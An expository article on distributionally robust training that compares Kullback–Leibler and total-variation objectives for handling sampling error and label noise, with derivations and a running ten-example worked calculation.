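# Distributionally robust training against sampling error and label noise with Kullback–Leibler and total-variation objectives

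## Background: learning from few examples and wrong labels

Distributionally robust training fits a machine-learning model when the training data may misrepresent the data the model will meet in use. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples, whereas distributionally robust training minimises the average loss under the worst probability distribution within a chosen distance of those examples. Training data are commonly unrepresentative because there are too few examples or because some of the labels are wrong. Kullback–Leibler divergence is the usual distance when there are too few examples, and total variation is the usual distance when labels are wrong.

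### Risk and its estimate

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, the example that Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses to introduce classification. Each example is a pair (x, y) of an image and a label. The model has parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and a loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly it does on that pair. The simplest choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If photographs and their labels come from a distribution P, the true risk is the expected loss on a fresh draw:

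R(θ) = E_P[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

With the 0–1 loss, the true risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows P. What one has is n training examples, and their average loss is the empirical risk:

R̂(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the θ with the lowest R̂. R̂ is the expected loss under the empirical distribution P̂, which gives each training example weight 1/n, so ERM uses P̂ in place of P.

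All of this assumes that future photographs come from the same source as the training set. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, compares a learner for which this assumption fails to an animal that knows which savannah plants are edible but finds itself in a rain forest.

### Sampling error

Suppose for now that every label is correct and the photographs are independent draws from P. For one fixed model, R̂ still differs from R by chance, typically by about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% has σ = 0.3, so its observed error rate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points on 100 photographs and about 0.3 on 10,000. This difference is called sampling error. Because it falls as 1/√n, Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*,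 consider it perhaps the mildest cause of overfitting.

Sampling error is a more serious problem than the calculation for a fixed model suggests, because ERM searches through many models for the one with the lowest training loss. This search favours models that happen to fit the particular sample well, so the chosen model's training loss tends to understate its true risk. Bennouna and Van Parys give the example of a sample that, by chance, contains many more dogs than cats, although the two are equally common in P. ERM then lowers the error on dogs at the expense of cats.

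### Label noise

Now let the labels go wrong. Suppose that each cat-or-dog label flips independently with probability η, and consider a model whose true error rate is R. It disagrees with the recorded label either when it is wrong and the label is right, which has probability (1 − η)R, or when it is right and the label is wrong, which has probability η(1 − R). The total is

noisy error rate = η + (1 − 2η)R

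With η = 0.2, a classifier with 5% true error disagrees with 23% of the recorded labels, and one with 15% true error disagrees with 29%. More data make the estimates of these rates more precise but no closer to the true error rates, because as n grows, P̂ approaches the distribution of noisy examples rather than P.

Whether ERM picks a bad classifier is a separate matter. The formula keeps classifiers in their true order as long as η is below one half, so ERM on the 0–1 loss can still find the best one. The noise does shrink the gap between them, here from 10 points to 6, and a smaller gap takes more examples to detect. Diochnos proves that if one of N candidate classifiers is perfect, then

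n ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples are enough for ERM to pick a classifier with true error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is about 2.8 at 20% noise and 25 at 40%.

Little of this reassurance carries over to deep learning, because neural networks train on smoother losses than the 0–1 loss and have enough parameters to memorise wrong labels. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, cite experiments in which networks fitted an entire training set whatever proportion of its labels was corrupt, and then generalised poorly. They also trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, with 40% of the labels wrong. Even with data augmentation, weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation combined, its test accuracy was well below that of a network trained on clean labels. Label noise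 also occurs in real datasets, where the rates they collect range from 8.0% to 38.5%.

The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Throughout, the noise rate η is the fraction of training examples whose label differs from the true one.

Under symmetric noise, every wrong label is equally likely. With k classes, a label stays correct with probability 1 − η and becomes each of the other classes with probability η/(k − 1). Some papers use a different convention, which matters when comparing them. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement label as a random draw from all classes, including the true one. With ten classes, a nominal rate of 40% then changes only 36% of the labels, because a tenth of the replacements match the true label.

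Class-dependent noise, which many papers call asymmetric, makes some labelling errors more likely than others. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which is more likely to be mislabelled as a cat than as a fish. With two classes, the noise has two flip rates, one for each class. The standard condition is that they sum to less than one, so one of them may exceed one half. Diochnos notes that this can happen with pseudo-labels, which an earlier model produces, because that model may be systematically wrong about part of the data.

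Real annotators also find some images harder than others. Input-dependent noise models this by letting the flip probability η(x) vary with the image. Massart noise, the version usually studied in theory, keeps η(x) below a fixed bound under one half. Ma and colleagues simulate input-dependent noise with a network trained on the clean test set. For each training image, they remove the true class from the network's predicted probabilities and draw the wrong label in proportion to the rest, so mistakes tend to fall on the classes the image most resembles. Medical labelling takes expertise and doctors disagree, so this noise is closer to medical practice than evenly scattered errors are.

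Finally, an adversary may choose the wrong labels in order to do harm. The harm depends largely on whether the adversary also chooses which examples to mislabel. In malicious classification noise, each label is independently made available to the adversary with probability η, and the adversary decides whether to flip it. Diochnos shows that the sample size above still suffices for ERM, because declining to flip a label only reduces the number of wrong labels. In a poisoning attack, the adversary also picks the examples, up to a limit, and can concentrate the flips. For example, the adversary can flip just over half of the labels in a region of inputs that holds slightly more than 10% of the data. A classifier flexible enough to fit that region separately will get all of it wrong, so flipping little more than 5% of all labels produces a 10% error rate. An adversary who can replace the image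 as well as the label can do comparable harm without choosing which examples to corrupt. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε once such corruption reaches a rate of ε/(1 + ε), which is about 4.8% for ε = 5%.

### Cross-entropy and error rate

Most neural classifiers output a probability for each class and are trained on the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Test cross-entropy and test error rate can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose one classifier of animal photographs gives the right animal a probability of 0.6 on every photograph. It makes no errors and has a cross-entropy of 0.51. Another gives the right animal a probability of 0.99 on 95 photographs out of 100 and 0.2 on the other five, which it misclassifies. Its error rate is 5%, but its cross-entropy is 0.09. A result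 about test loss therefore need not hold for accuracy, and experiments on robust training do not all measure the same one.

Label noise widens the gap between the two measures. The formula for the noisy error rate works because the 0–1 losses on a label and on its opposite always add up to 1, which is not true of cross-entropy losses. For example, two classifiers that give the correct label of every photograph probabilities of 0.98 and 0.8 have cross-entropies of 0.02 and 0.22 on clean labels. Flipping 20% of the labels at random raises these to 0.80 and 0.50. Both classifiers still have a true error rate of zero, but the more confident one now has the higher cross-entropy because its loss is very large on each wrong label that it correctly contradicts.

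### The worst case over a set of distributions

ERM trusts P̂ completely. Distributionally robust training replaces the average under P̂ with a worst case:

min over θ of [ max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] ]

The ambiguity set U is a collection of distributions whose distance from the training distribution P̂ is at most a given radius. At radius zero, U contains only P̂, and the problem reduces to ERM. If U contains P, the inner maximum is at least the true risk for every θ, so training minimizes an upper bound on the true risk. A larger radius makes U more likely to contain P but loosens the bound. The choice of distance determines which examples gain weight in the worst case.

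In their *Acta Numerica* survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2025) trace the field to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. For decades, most ambiguity sets contained every distribution with given moments. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets included implausible candidates that ample data could have ruled out. Ben-Tal and co-workers in 2013, and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016, instead used sets of distributions close to a reference distribution, typically the empirical one, with a radius that can shrink as data accumulate. The phrase "distributional robustness" comes from robust statistics, where Peter Huber used it in 1981 for methods that withstand outliers. Kuhn and colleagues observe that many estimators from robust statistics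 can be derived with the same mathematics by optimising for the best distribution in the set instead of the worst.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence and total variation

Both distances belong to the family of f-divergences (φ-divergences in the survey). Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Then for distributions Q and P over possible examples z,

D_f(Q‖P) = Σ_z P(z) f(Q(z)/P(z))

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. The ratio Q(z)/P(z) is 1 wherever the two distributions agree, and f sets the price of departing from 1. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses f(s) = s ln s, and total variation (TV) uses f(s) = ½|s − 1|:

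KL(Q‖P) = Σ_z Q(z) ln(Q(z)/P(z))

TV(Q, P) = ½ Σ_z |Q(z) − P(z)|

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any one event, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is symmetric, but KL divergence is not, and the two directions of KL produce different ambiguity sets. KL(Q‖P̂) is infinite if Q gives any weight to an example outside the training set. KL(P̂‖Q) can be finite when Q puts weight on unseen examples, but it is infinite if Q gives no weight to a training example. Kuhn and colleagues reserve the name "Kullback–Leibler" for the set built on the first direction and call the other the likelihood ambiguity set, but many papers write "KL" for either.

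Suppose P is half cats and half dogs while Q is 60% cats. The total variation is 0.1 and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.0201. Pinsker's inequality links the two:

TV(Q, P) ≤ √(KL(Q‖P)/2)

This form of the inequality requires KL in nats (natural logarithms). Here the right-hand side is 0.1003, so the bound is nearly exact. A small total variation, however, puts no limit on KL. If we replace one of 100 distinct training examples with a new photograph of the same weight, the total variation between the old and new distributions is 0.01, but the KL divergence is infinite in both directions. Correcting a single wrong label has the same effect, because it replaces one pair (x, y) with a different one.

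### Ten training losses

One small example will serve for all the objectives that follow. A classifier has ten training photographs. Its loss is 0.1 on eight of them, 0.5 on the ninth and 2.0 on the tenth, and the tenth carries the wrong label. The largest possible loss is 4. The empirical risk is

(8 × 0.1 + 0.5 + 2.0) / 10 = 0.33

The mislabelled photograph contributes 0.20 of the average loss of 0.33. If the losses are cross-entropies for classifying cats and dogs, its loss of 2.0 means that the model gives the recorded label a probability of about 0.14 and the true label about 0.86. With the label corrected, the photograph's loss would be about 0.15 and the average over all ten would fall to about 0.14. The model classifies all ten correctly, but the wrong label makes it appear to have made one error. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the cap of 4 requires the model to give each class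 a probability of at least about 1.8%.

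## The Kullback–Leibler objective and sampling error

The KL objective is the worst-case average loss when the ambiguity set is a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius r around P̂. It has two versions, one for each direction of the divergence. The constraint KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ r restricts Q to reweightings of the training examples, while KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ r also allows Q to include unseen examples. At small radii the two versions are nearly equal, and both add a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses to the empirical risk. At larger radii they differ more, and the theory of sampling error supports using KL(P̂‖Q) over KL(Q‖P̂).

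### Reweighting the training examples

Write ℓᵢ for the loss on training example i and qᵢ for the weight that Q gives it. Since P̂ gives every example weight 1/n, KL(Q‖P̂) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(n qᵢ). To find the worst case, take any λ > 0 and let Q_λ be the distribution with weights proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ). Putting these weights into the definition of KL divergence gives, for every Q on the training examples,

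E_Q[ℓ] = λ ln[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/λ)] + λ KL(Q‖P̂) − λ KL(Q‖Q_λ)

KL(Q‖P̂) is at most r, and KL(Q‖Q_λ) is at least zero. The average loss under Q therefore cannot exceed the first term plus λr. Q_λ itself reaches this limit when λ is chosen so that KL(Q_λ‖P̂) = r. It follows that

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ] = min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ ln[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/λ)] }

The right-hand side is the dual problem, which requires a search over one number, λ, instead of n weights. A large λ corresponds to a small radius r and nearly equal weights. As λ falls, more weight moves to the examples with the highest losses, and once r reaches ln n, the worst case can put all the weight on a single example.

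The ten training losses from the background section are eight of 0.1, one of 0.5, and one of 2.0 on the mislabelled photograph. At λ = 1, their exponentials are 1.105 (eight times), 1.649 and 7.389, which sum to 17.88. The mislabelled photograph's weight rises from 0.10 to 7.389/17.88, or about 0.41, while the weight of each of the eight easy photographs falls to 0.062. The divergence of these weights from P̂ is about 0.34, so they are the worst case for r = 0.34. The objective is 0.92, compared with an empirical risk of 0.33, and the mislabelled photograph contributes nine tenths of it.

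The gradient of the objective is the average of the examples' gradients under the worst-case weights, so at this radius one mislabeled photograph gets 41% of the weight in a training step. Fixing λ instead of r avoids the search over λ, but the radius then changes as the losses change.

This version does not help if a network has memorised its training set and every training loss is zero, because the objective is then zero at every radius, however the examples are weighted.

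### Adding examples that the sample missed

Under the constraint KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ r, the weights on the training examples need not sum to one, because Q can place the remainder elsewhere. For distinct training examples the constraint is

−(1/n) Σᵢ ln(n qᵢ) ≤ r

Let L be the largest loss that any possible example can have, and take any number ν ≥ L. The average of ν − ℓ under Q is at least Σᵢ qᵢ(ν − ℓᵢ), since unseen examples can only add to it. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, this sum is at least the geometric mean of the n numbers n qᵢ(ν − ℓᵢ). The constraint keeps the geometric mean of the n qᵢ at or above e^(−r). Together these steps give the dual:

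max over Q of E_Q[ℓ] = min over ν ≥ L of { ν − e^(−r) Πᵢ (ν − ℓᵢ)^(1/n) }

The two sides are equal when all the products qᵢ(ν − ℓᵢ) are the same, so the worst-case weights are proportional to 1/(ν − ℓᵢ). If ν = L, any weight left over goes to an unseen example with the largest possible loss.

The table compares the weights for the ten losses at r = 0.34, with the largest possible loss set to 4 as before.

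| Objective | Each photograph with loss 0.1 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 2.0 (wrong label) | Unseen example with loss 4 | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 |
| KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ 0.34 | 0.062 | 0.092 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.92 |
| KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ 0.34 | 0.066 | 0.073 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 1.43 |

KL(P̂‖Q) gives the higher objective but puts much less emphasis on the mislabelled photograph. More than a quarter of its weight goes to a hypothetical example whose loss equals the cap. The cap does not depend on θ, so that example contributes nothing to the gradient.

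The worst case puts weight on unseen examples only when the radius r is large enough. Shifting a little weight among training examples increases the divergence in proportion to the square of the shift, while moving weight to unseen examples increases it in proportion to the shift itself. For the ten losses, the worst case therefore keeps all its weight on the training examples until r reaches about 0.024.

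With cross-entropy, this objective is infinite for every r > 0 unless the loss is capped at L, because Q can always put some weight on an unseen example with an arbitrarily large loss. With the cap, a network with zero loss on every training example has an objective of (1 − e^(−r))L. This value is more cautious than zero, but it is the same for every network that fits the sample perfectly, so it gives no basis for choosing among them.

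### Why a small radius penalises variance

Suppose r is small enough that Q only reweights. Write the weights as qᵢ = (1 + uᵢ)/n, where the uᵢ sum to zero. For small uᵢ, both KL divergences are approximately half the average of the uᵢ², so the constraint becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ² ≤ 2r

The increase in average loss is (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ(ℓᵢ − R̂). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most √(2r) times the standard deviation of the training losses, and it reaches that value when each uᵢ is proportional to ℓᵢ − R̂. So for either direction of the divergence,

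KL objective ≈ R̂ + √(2r · variance of the training losses)

Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, prove this expansion for KL(P̂‖Q) when every possible outcome appears in the sample, with an error that shrinks faster than √r. The ten losses have a variance of 0.324 and a standard deviation of 0.57. At r = 0.013, the formula gives 0.421 and the exact objective for KL(Q‖P̂) is 0.426. At r = 0.34, the formula gives 0.80 and the exact objective is 0.92. One large value skews the losses, and the exponential weights are more sensitive to it than the variance is.

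The variance term helps because sampling error is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss, which differs between models. ERM therefore tends to pick models with variable losses that happened to do well on this sample. With a radius of r = z²/(2n), the added term is zσ̂/√n, where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the loss on the training set, so the objective adds z standard errors to each model's average training loss.

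Suppose classifier A has a loss of 0.30 on every photograph, while classifier B has a loss of 3 on 11% of photographs and zero on the rest, for a true risk of 0.33. In a training sample of 100 photographs, B has a lower average loss than A when it fails on nine or fewer, which happens in 33% of samples. The KL objective replaces the average loss with the worst-case expected loss over distributions Q with KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ 0.005, which adds about one standard error to the average. B then scores better than A only if it fails on seven or fewer photographs, which happens in 13% of samples.

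This protection can also lead the KL objective to reject the better classifier. If the erratic classifier fails on only 9% of photographs, its true risk is 0.27 and it is the better choice, but the KL objective picks it in only 31% of samples, compared with 59% for ERM. Penalising variance helps when models with steadier losses are about as good as the alternatives.

Minimising the empirical risk plus the standard deviation directly means minimising a function that is usually not convex in θ, even if the loss is. That function can also decrease when the model does worse on an easy example, because raising a low loss brings it closer to the others and reduces the variance. The KL objective avoids both problems because it is a maximum of weighted averages of the losses, with non-negative weights. It is therefore convex whenever the loss is, and raising an example's loss never lowers the objective.

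### When the robust model learns faster

In *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, Duchi and Namkoong (2016) worked out when this penalty improves on ERM. They replaced KL with the chi-squared divergence, the f-divergence with f(s) = ½(s − 1)², and set the radius to ρ/n. For this divergence, the variance formula is exact as long as none of the weights it implies is negative. That condition holds for the ten losses at r = 0.34, so the chi-squared objective there equals the 0.80 computed above.

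Suppose the losses lie between 0 and M and the model applies a loss to a linear function of d inputs. Then, with high probability, the model θ̂ that minimises the robust objective satisfies

R(θ̂) ≤ min over θ of [ R(θ) + 2√(2ρ · Var(ℓ)/n) ] + 11Mρ/n

Here Var(ℓ) is the variance of the loss under the true distribution, and ρ must grow in proportion to d ln n. If some model has nearly the lowest risk and nearly constant loss, the square-root term is close to zero. The excess risk over the best model then falls at a rate of about (ln n)/n rather than 1/√n.

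ERM can also achieve the faster rate. A standard bound for ERM has the same form, but with M times the best model's risk in place of the variance, so the rate is fast when the best model has almost no loss. For losses between 0 and M, the variance is never more than M times the risk, so the robust condition is easier to meet. If the labels were coin flips, for example, the best classifier would give each class a probability of one half. Its cross-entropy would be 0.69 on every photograph, so its risk would be far from zero but its variance would be zero. Both results are upper bounds, though, and a smaller upper bound does not prove that the robust model is better. When the risk curves upwards steeply enough around its minimum, both methods achieve the faster rate.

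Duchi and Namkoong construct a median-estimation problem in which ERM provably converges more slowly than the robust estimate. The data take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability and the value 0 with probability δ = 1/√n, so the true median is 0. ERM chooses −1 or 1 if that value makes up more than half of the sample, and for n ≥ 20 its excess risk is at least 1/√n with probability at least 0.088. The robust estimate has an excess risk of at most 45(ln n)/n with probability at least 1 − 4/n. With these constants, the robust guarantee drops below 1/√n only when n exceeds about 330,000. The example also depends on subtracting |x| from the usual loss |θ − x|, which does not change ERM's choice but makes the loss at the true median zero for every data point.

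Their simulation gives a larger gap at ordinary sample sizes. It has 50 parameters and the loss

ℓ(θ; x) = ½‖θ − v‖² + x·(θ − v)

where v is the correct answer and x is pure noise with mean zero. They ran each setting 1,200 times. At one noise level, with 100 examples, the average excess risk was 0.042 for ERM and 0.0076 for the robust method. With 1,000 examples it was 0.0042 for ERM and below 10⁻¹⁷ for the robust method. This is zero up to rounding error, and it shows how favourable the setting is. At θ = v the loss is zero whatever the noise, so the standard deviation has a sharp minimum there. ERM follows the noise a little way from v, while the penalty rises steeply enough on every side to hold the robust solution in place. Duchi and Namkoong themselves describe the example as one that favours their method. On real classification data they report better performance on rare classes at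 a minor cost on common ones.

They also measure how much worse the method does than ERM when ERM is already close to the best possible. With many examples, the robust estimate is as variable as the ERM estimate but has a bias of order √(ρ/n), which increases its expected excess risk by an amount proportional to ρ/n. The bias depends on how quickly the standard deviation of the loss changes near the best θ. It disappears in linear regression with Gaussian noise and a correct model, because a small change from the best θ barely changes that standard deviation.

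### How likely an unrepresentative sample is

Both directions of the divergence lead to the variance formula, so the formula can't be used to choose between them. A reason to prefer one direction comes from large-deviation theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events fall as the sample size grows.

Suppose there are m possible examples, and ask how likely a sample from P is to have the frequencies P̂. Any one sequence of n examples with those frequencies has probability exp(n Σ_z P̂(z) ln P(z)). There are at most exp(−n Σ_z P̂(z) ln P̂(z)) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives

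probability of the frequencies P̂ ≤ exp(−n · KL(P̂‖P))

The sample comes first in the divergence and the truth second. A sample of n examples can have at most (n + 1)^m different sets of frequencies, which leads to a version of Sanov's theorem:

probability that KL(P̂‖P) > r ≤ (n + 1)^m e^(−rn)

In the earlier example, the population is half cats and the sample is at least 60% cats. The divergence at 60% is 0.0201. This event is simple enough that the factor (n + 1)^m is unnecessary, so the probability of drawing such a sample is at most e^(−0.0201n), or 0.13 for 100 photographs and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for 1,000.

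The ball KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ r contains every distribution Q that gives the observed data at least e^(−rn) times the likelihood that P̂ gives them, so it contains the distributions that could plausibly have produced the sample. The ball KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ r leaves out many of these. Suppose 1% of photographs show a rare breed. A sample of 100 contains none of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Then KL(P‖P̂) is infinite and the second ball excludes the true distribution P at any radius, while KL(P̂‖P) can be as low as 0.01.

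### The least conservative safe estimate

Van Parys and colleagues use this argument to ask which estimate of the true risk is best, without assuming that it should involve a worst case. They consider every continuous function of P̂ as a candidate and assume a finite number of possible examples. They call it disappointment when the true risk for a given θ is higher than the estimate. If the estimate is the empirical risk, this happens about half the time for a fixed model, however large the sample. For every θ and every true distribution, they require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as e^(−rn), ignoring factors that change more slowly.

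Many estimates meet this requirement, including some that are far too high to be useful. Van Parys and colleagues prove that the KL objective with KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ r is at least as low as any other qualifying estimate for every θ and every possible sample.

To prove this, suppose a rival gives a lower value for some θ and some sample P̂. The ball around P̂ then contains a distribution Q with average loss above the rival's value and KL(P̂‖Q) slightly below r. If Q is the true distribution, the probability of samples close to P̂ falls more slowly than e^(−rn). The rival's value is below the true average loss on those samples, so the rival violates the requirement.

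The guarantee covers the model that training selects as well as a model fixed in advance. Whenever KL(P̂‖P) ≤ r, the true distribution P lies in the ball, and the objective is at least the true risk for every θ simultaneously. The guarantee therefore fails with probability at most (n + 1)^m e^(−rn) for any sample size n. For photographs this bound is useless in practice, because m counts every possible combination of image and label.

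"Optimal" here describes the estimate of the risk, so the chosen model may not have the lowest true risk. The requirement is also severe. Because r stays fixed as n grows, the objective remains about √(2r) standard deviations above the empirical risk even with unlimited data.

### Settling for a fixed level of confidence

In most applications, a 5% chance of understating the loss is acceptable, and it need not shrink exponentially as the sample grows. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows that a much smaller ball is then enough. Lam uses KL(P̂‖Q) but allows Q to put weight only on the training examples. The dual above still holds, with the largest training loss in place of L.

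The usual way to choose the radius is to make the ball contain P with 95% probability. With k possible outcomes, the radius is about 1/(2n) times the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Lam tested this choice on the newsvendor problem, with 30 observations of demand and a fixed order quantity. The lowest and highest average losses over the ball form an interval that should contain the true average loss 95% of the time. In 1,000 repetitions, the interval contained the true average loss 99.6% of the time with five possible levels of demand and 100% with ten or more, which means the ball was far too large.

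The excess arises because a distribution over k outcomes has k − 1 free parameters, while the average loss of a fixed decision is one number. Most ways P̂ can differ from P barely affect that number. Lam therefore uses one degree of freedom, which gives a radius of 3.84/(2n) for any k. The usual radius for 20 outcomes is 30.1/(2n). The smaller radius brought the coverage to between 94% and 96%.

The method works even when demand is continuous, in which case the ball cannot contain the true distribution P because no distribution on the observed values can equal it. Coverage was 94.5% with 50 observations, but only 91.9% with 20. Owen's empirical likelihood (1988) explains this result. It builds confidence intervals by reweighting the data, and their coverage approaches the intended level as n grows.

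A radius chosen for one fixed decision is too small when training searches over many, because the search can select the decision whose average loss the sample understates most. Lam enlarges the radius to q/(2n), where q accounts for the largest standardised error over all θ. The upper end of the interval is then approximately R̂ + √q · σ̂/√n, which again adds a multiple of the standard error. The result requires a limit on the complexity of the set of models, which excludes any set rich enough to fit every sample of every size. Bennouna and Van Parys conclude that a variance penalty protects efficiently when the probability of failure is allowed to fall more slowly than exponentially as n grows.

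### Continuous data and smoothed divergences

Continuous pixel values are also a problem for the exponential guarantee. P̂ gives positive probability to individual images, whereas a continuous P gives each of them probability zero, so KL(P̂‖P) is infinite for every sample. The KL objective still bounds the true risk with the promised probability for a fixed model with a continuous loss, but it may not do so for the model that training selects.

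Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that the KL objective may not bound the true risk of the parameter that minimises it. They draw data uniformly from the interval between −1 and 1 and construct a continuous loss with a single parameter. For every r between 0 and ln 2, the minimising parameter has a true risk above the KL objective with probability one, at every sample size. This happens because the parameter controls a function that oscillates so fast that, for any finite sample, some value of the parameter fits the data.

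Memorisation has the same effect. Suppose a network has zero loss on every training example but an average loss of L/2 on new ones, as happens under the 0–1 loss when the labels are coin flips. Its KL objective is (1 − e^(−r))L, which is below L/2 whenever r < ln 2. Under the 0–1 loss with r = 0.1, the objective is 9.5%, while the true error rate is 50%.

Their remedy is to let the training examples move slightly before measuring the divergence. The smoothed divergence between P̂ and Q is

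min over P′ of KL(P′‖Q), where P′ lies within distance ε of P̂

The distance between P′ and P̂ can be the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. P′ can then spread the probability of each training image over its neighbourhood, so a continuous Q can lie at a finite divergence. For any ε > 0, the worst case over this larger ball bounds the true risk for all θ at once, with a failure probability that falls at rate r. This guarantee requires a bounded set of possible examples and a mild continuity condition on the loss, but no limit on the complexity of the models. As ε shrinks to zero, the estimate approaches the least conservative one that meets the requirement, as the plain KL objective does for finite outcomes.

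The finite-sample bound has the same drawback. It multiplies e^(−rn) by 8/ε raised to the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the set of possible examples. That number grows exponentially with the dimension, and a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 dimensions. For such data, the result establishes the rate at which the risk of failure eventually falls, but gives no usable probability at realistic sample sizes.

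Liu and colleagues prove the same guarantee with the Lévy–Prokhorov distance in place of Wasserstein. Under that distance, a fraction of up to ε of the probability may move any distance, and the rest may move by at most ε, so the smoothed ball also allows for a few training examples that are entirely wrong.

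## The total-variation objective and corrupted examples

The total-variation (TV) objective is the worst-case average loss over all distributions within total variation α of the empirical distribution P̂. It suits training data in which a limited share of the examples is wrong, however large the errors are. The objective is an upper bound on the average loss over the training set before corruption. No smaller upper bound is guaranteed to hold if we know only how much of the data may be wrong, but knowing how the errors arise can make the bound much smaller.

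### From corrupted examples to a bound

Suppose that someone collects n correct examples, the clean sample, and that mistakes or an attacker then replace some of them. Training sees only the result, P̂. The argument for the TV objective runs as follows:

1. The corruption replaced at most αn of the n examples.
2. The clean sample therefore lies within total variation α of P̂.
3. The worst case over that ball is therefore at least the average loss on the clean sample.

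The limit on the number of replacements is the only assumption about the corruption. The errors may depend on the images and on one another, and a replacement may differ from the original in its label, its image or both. The argument therefore covers symmetric noise, input-dependent noise and poisoning. However, the limit must be known, and the noise rate alone is not enough to determine it. If each of 1,000 labels is independently wrong with probability 0.1, the wrong labels exceed 10% of the sample about half the time. They exceed 12% about 2% of the time, so α = 0.12 would be a safer choice than 0.10.

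Each replacement moves a weight of 1/n from one example to another, which changes the probability of any event by at most 1/n. After αn replacements, no event's probability has changed by more than α, so the total-variation distance between the original and corrupted samples is at most α.

The last step holds because the clean sample is one of the distributions in the ball. It requires the loss to have a finite maximum, since the ball also contains distributions with unseen examples. It holds with certainty for every θ at once, so it covers the model that training selects, however complex the set of models is.

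The bound does not account for sampling error, because it applies to the average loss on n clean examples and not to the true risk. A network that memorises 100 correctly labelled photographs has a clean average loss of zero, whatever its error rate on new photographs. Increasing α is not a principled fix. If P is continuous, its total-variation distance from the empirical distribution of any finite sample is 1, so no ball with α below 1 contains P.

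Bennouna and Van Parys therefore state their version of the result for unlimited data. If each example has a probability below α of being corrupt, the true distribution lies within TV distance α of the distribution of the corrupted data, so the worst-case risk within that distance is at least the true risk. For finite samples, Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, add a KL ball of radius r to the TV ball. Their guarantee requires the corrupted share to stay below α by some margin and fails with probability at most e^(−rn) times a constant greater than one. Setting r to zero leaves only the TV objective, but the bound on the failure probability then exceeds one, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the test loss.

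### A formula for the worst case

Take any distribution Q in the ball and let a be its total variation from P̂, so that a ≤ α. Q and P̂ then have probability 1 − a in common. This common part consists of training examples with weights of at most 1/n each, so it contributes most to the average loss when it is made up of the examples with the highest losses. The rest of Q, with probability a, can lie anywhere, but its loss cannot exceed the largest possible loss L. Therefore

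E_Q[ℓ] ≤ (1 − a) · (average loss over the worst 1 − a of the examples) + a · L

Increasing a exchanges the lowest remaining losses for L, so the right-hand side is largest at a = α. A distribution that makes exactly this exchange reaches the limit. The average over the worst 1 − α of the examples is a conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), and the result is

TV objective = (1 − α) · CVaR + α · L

Bennouna and Van Parys prove the formula as a special case of a more general one that also allows small changes to the inputs, and Kuhn and colleagues derive it through the dual problem. Risk managers normally use CVaR for a small tail, such as the worst 5% of outcomes. Here CVaR covers nearly all the data and leaves out only the fraction α with the lowest losses.

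For the ten training losses with α = 0.1, the worst case removes one of the eight photographs with a loss of 0.1 and adds an unseen example with a loss of 4:

(7 × 0.1 + 0.5 + 2.0 + 4) / 10 = 0.72

The worst nine photographs have an average loss of 0.356, so the formula gives 0.9 × 0.356 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.72. The table also shows the result of replacing L with the largest loss in the batch, 2.0.

| Objective | Eight photographs with loss 0.1, together | Loss 0.5 | Loss 2.0 (wrong label) | Unseen example with loss 4 | Worst-case average |
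|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 |
| TV, α = 0.1, L = 4 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| TV, α = 0.1, batch maximum | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.52 |

The ball contains many distributions that no set of ten photographs could produce, such as one that gives a photograph a weight of 0.137. These extra distributions don't raise the worst-case loss here, because the worst case is a set of ten photographs with one replaced. The same is true whenever αn is a whole number.

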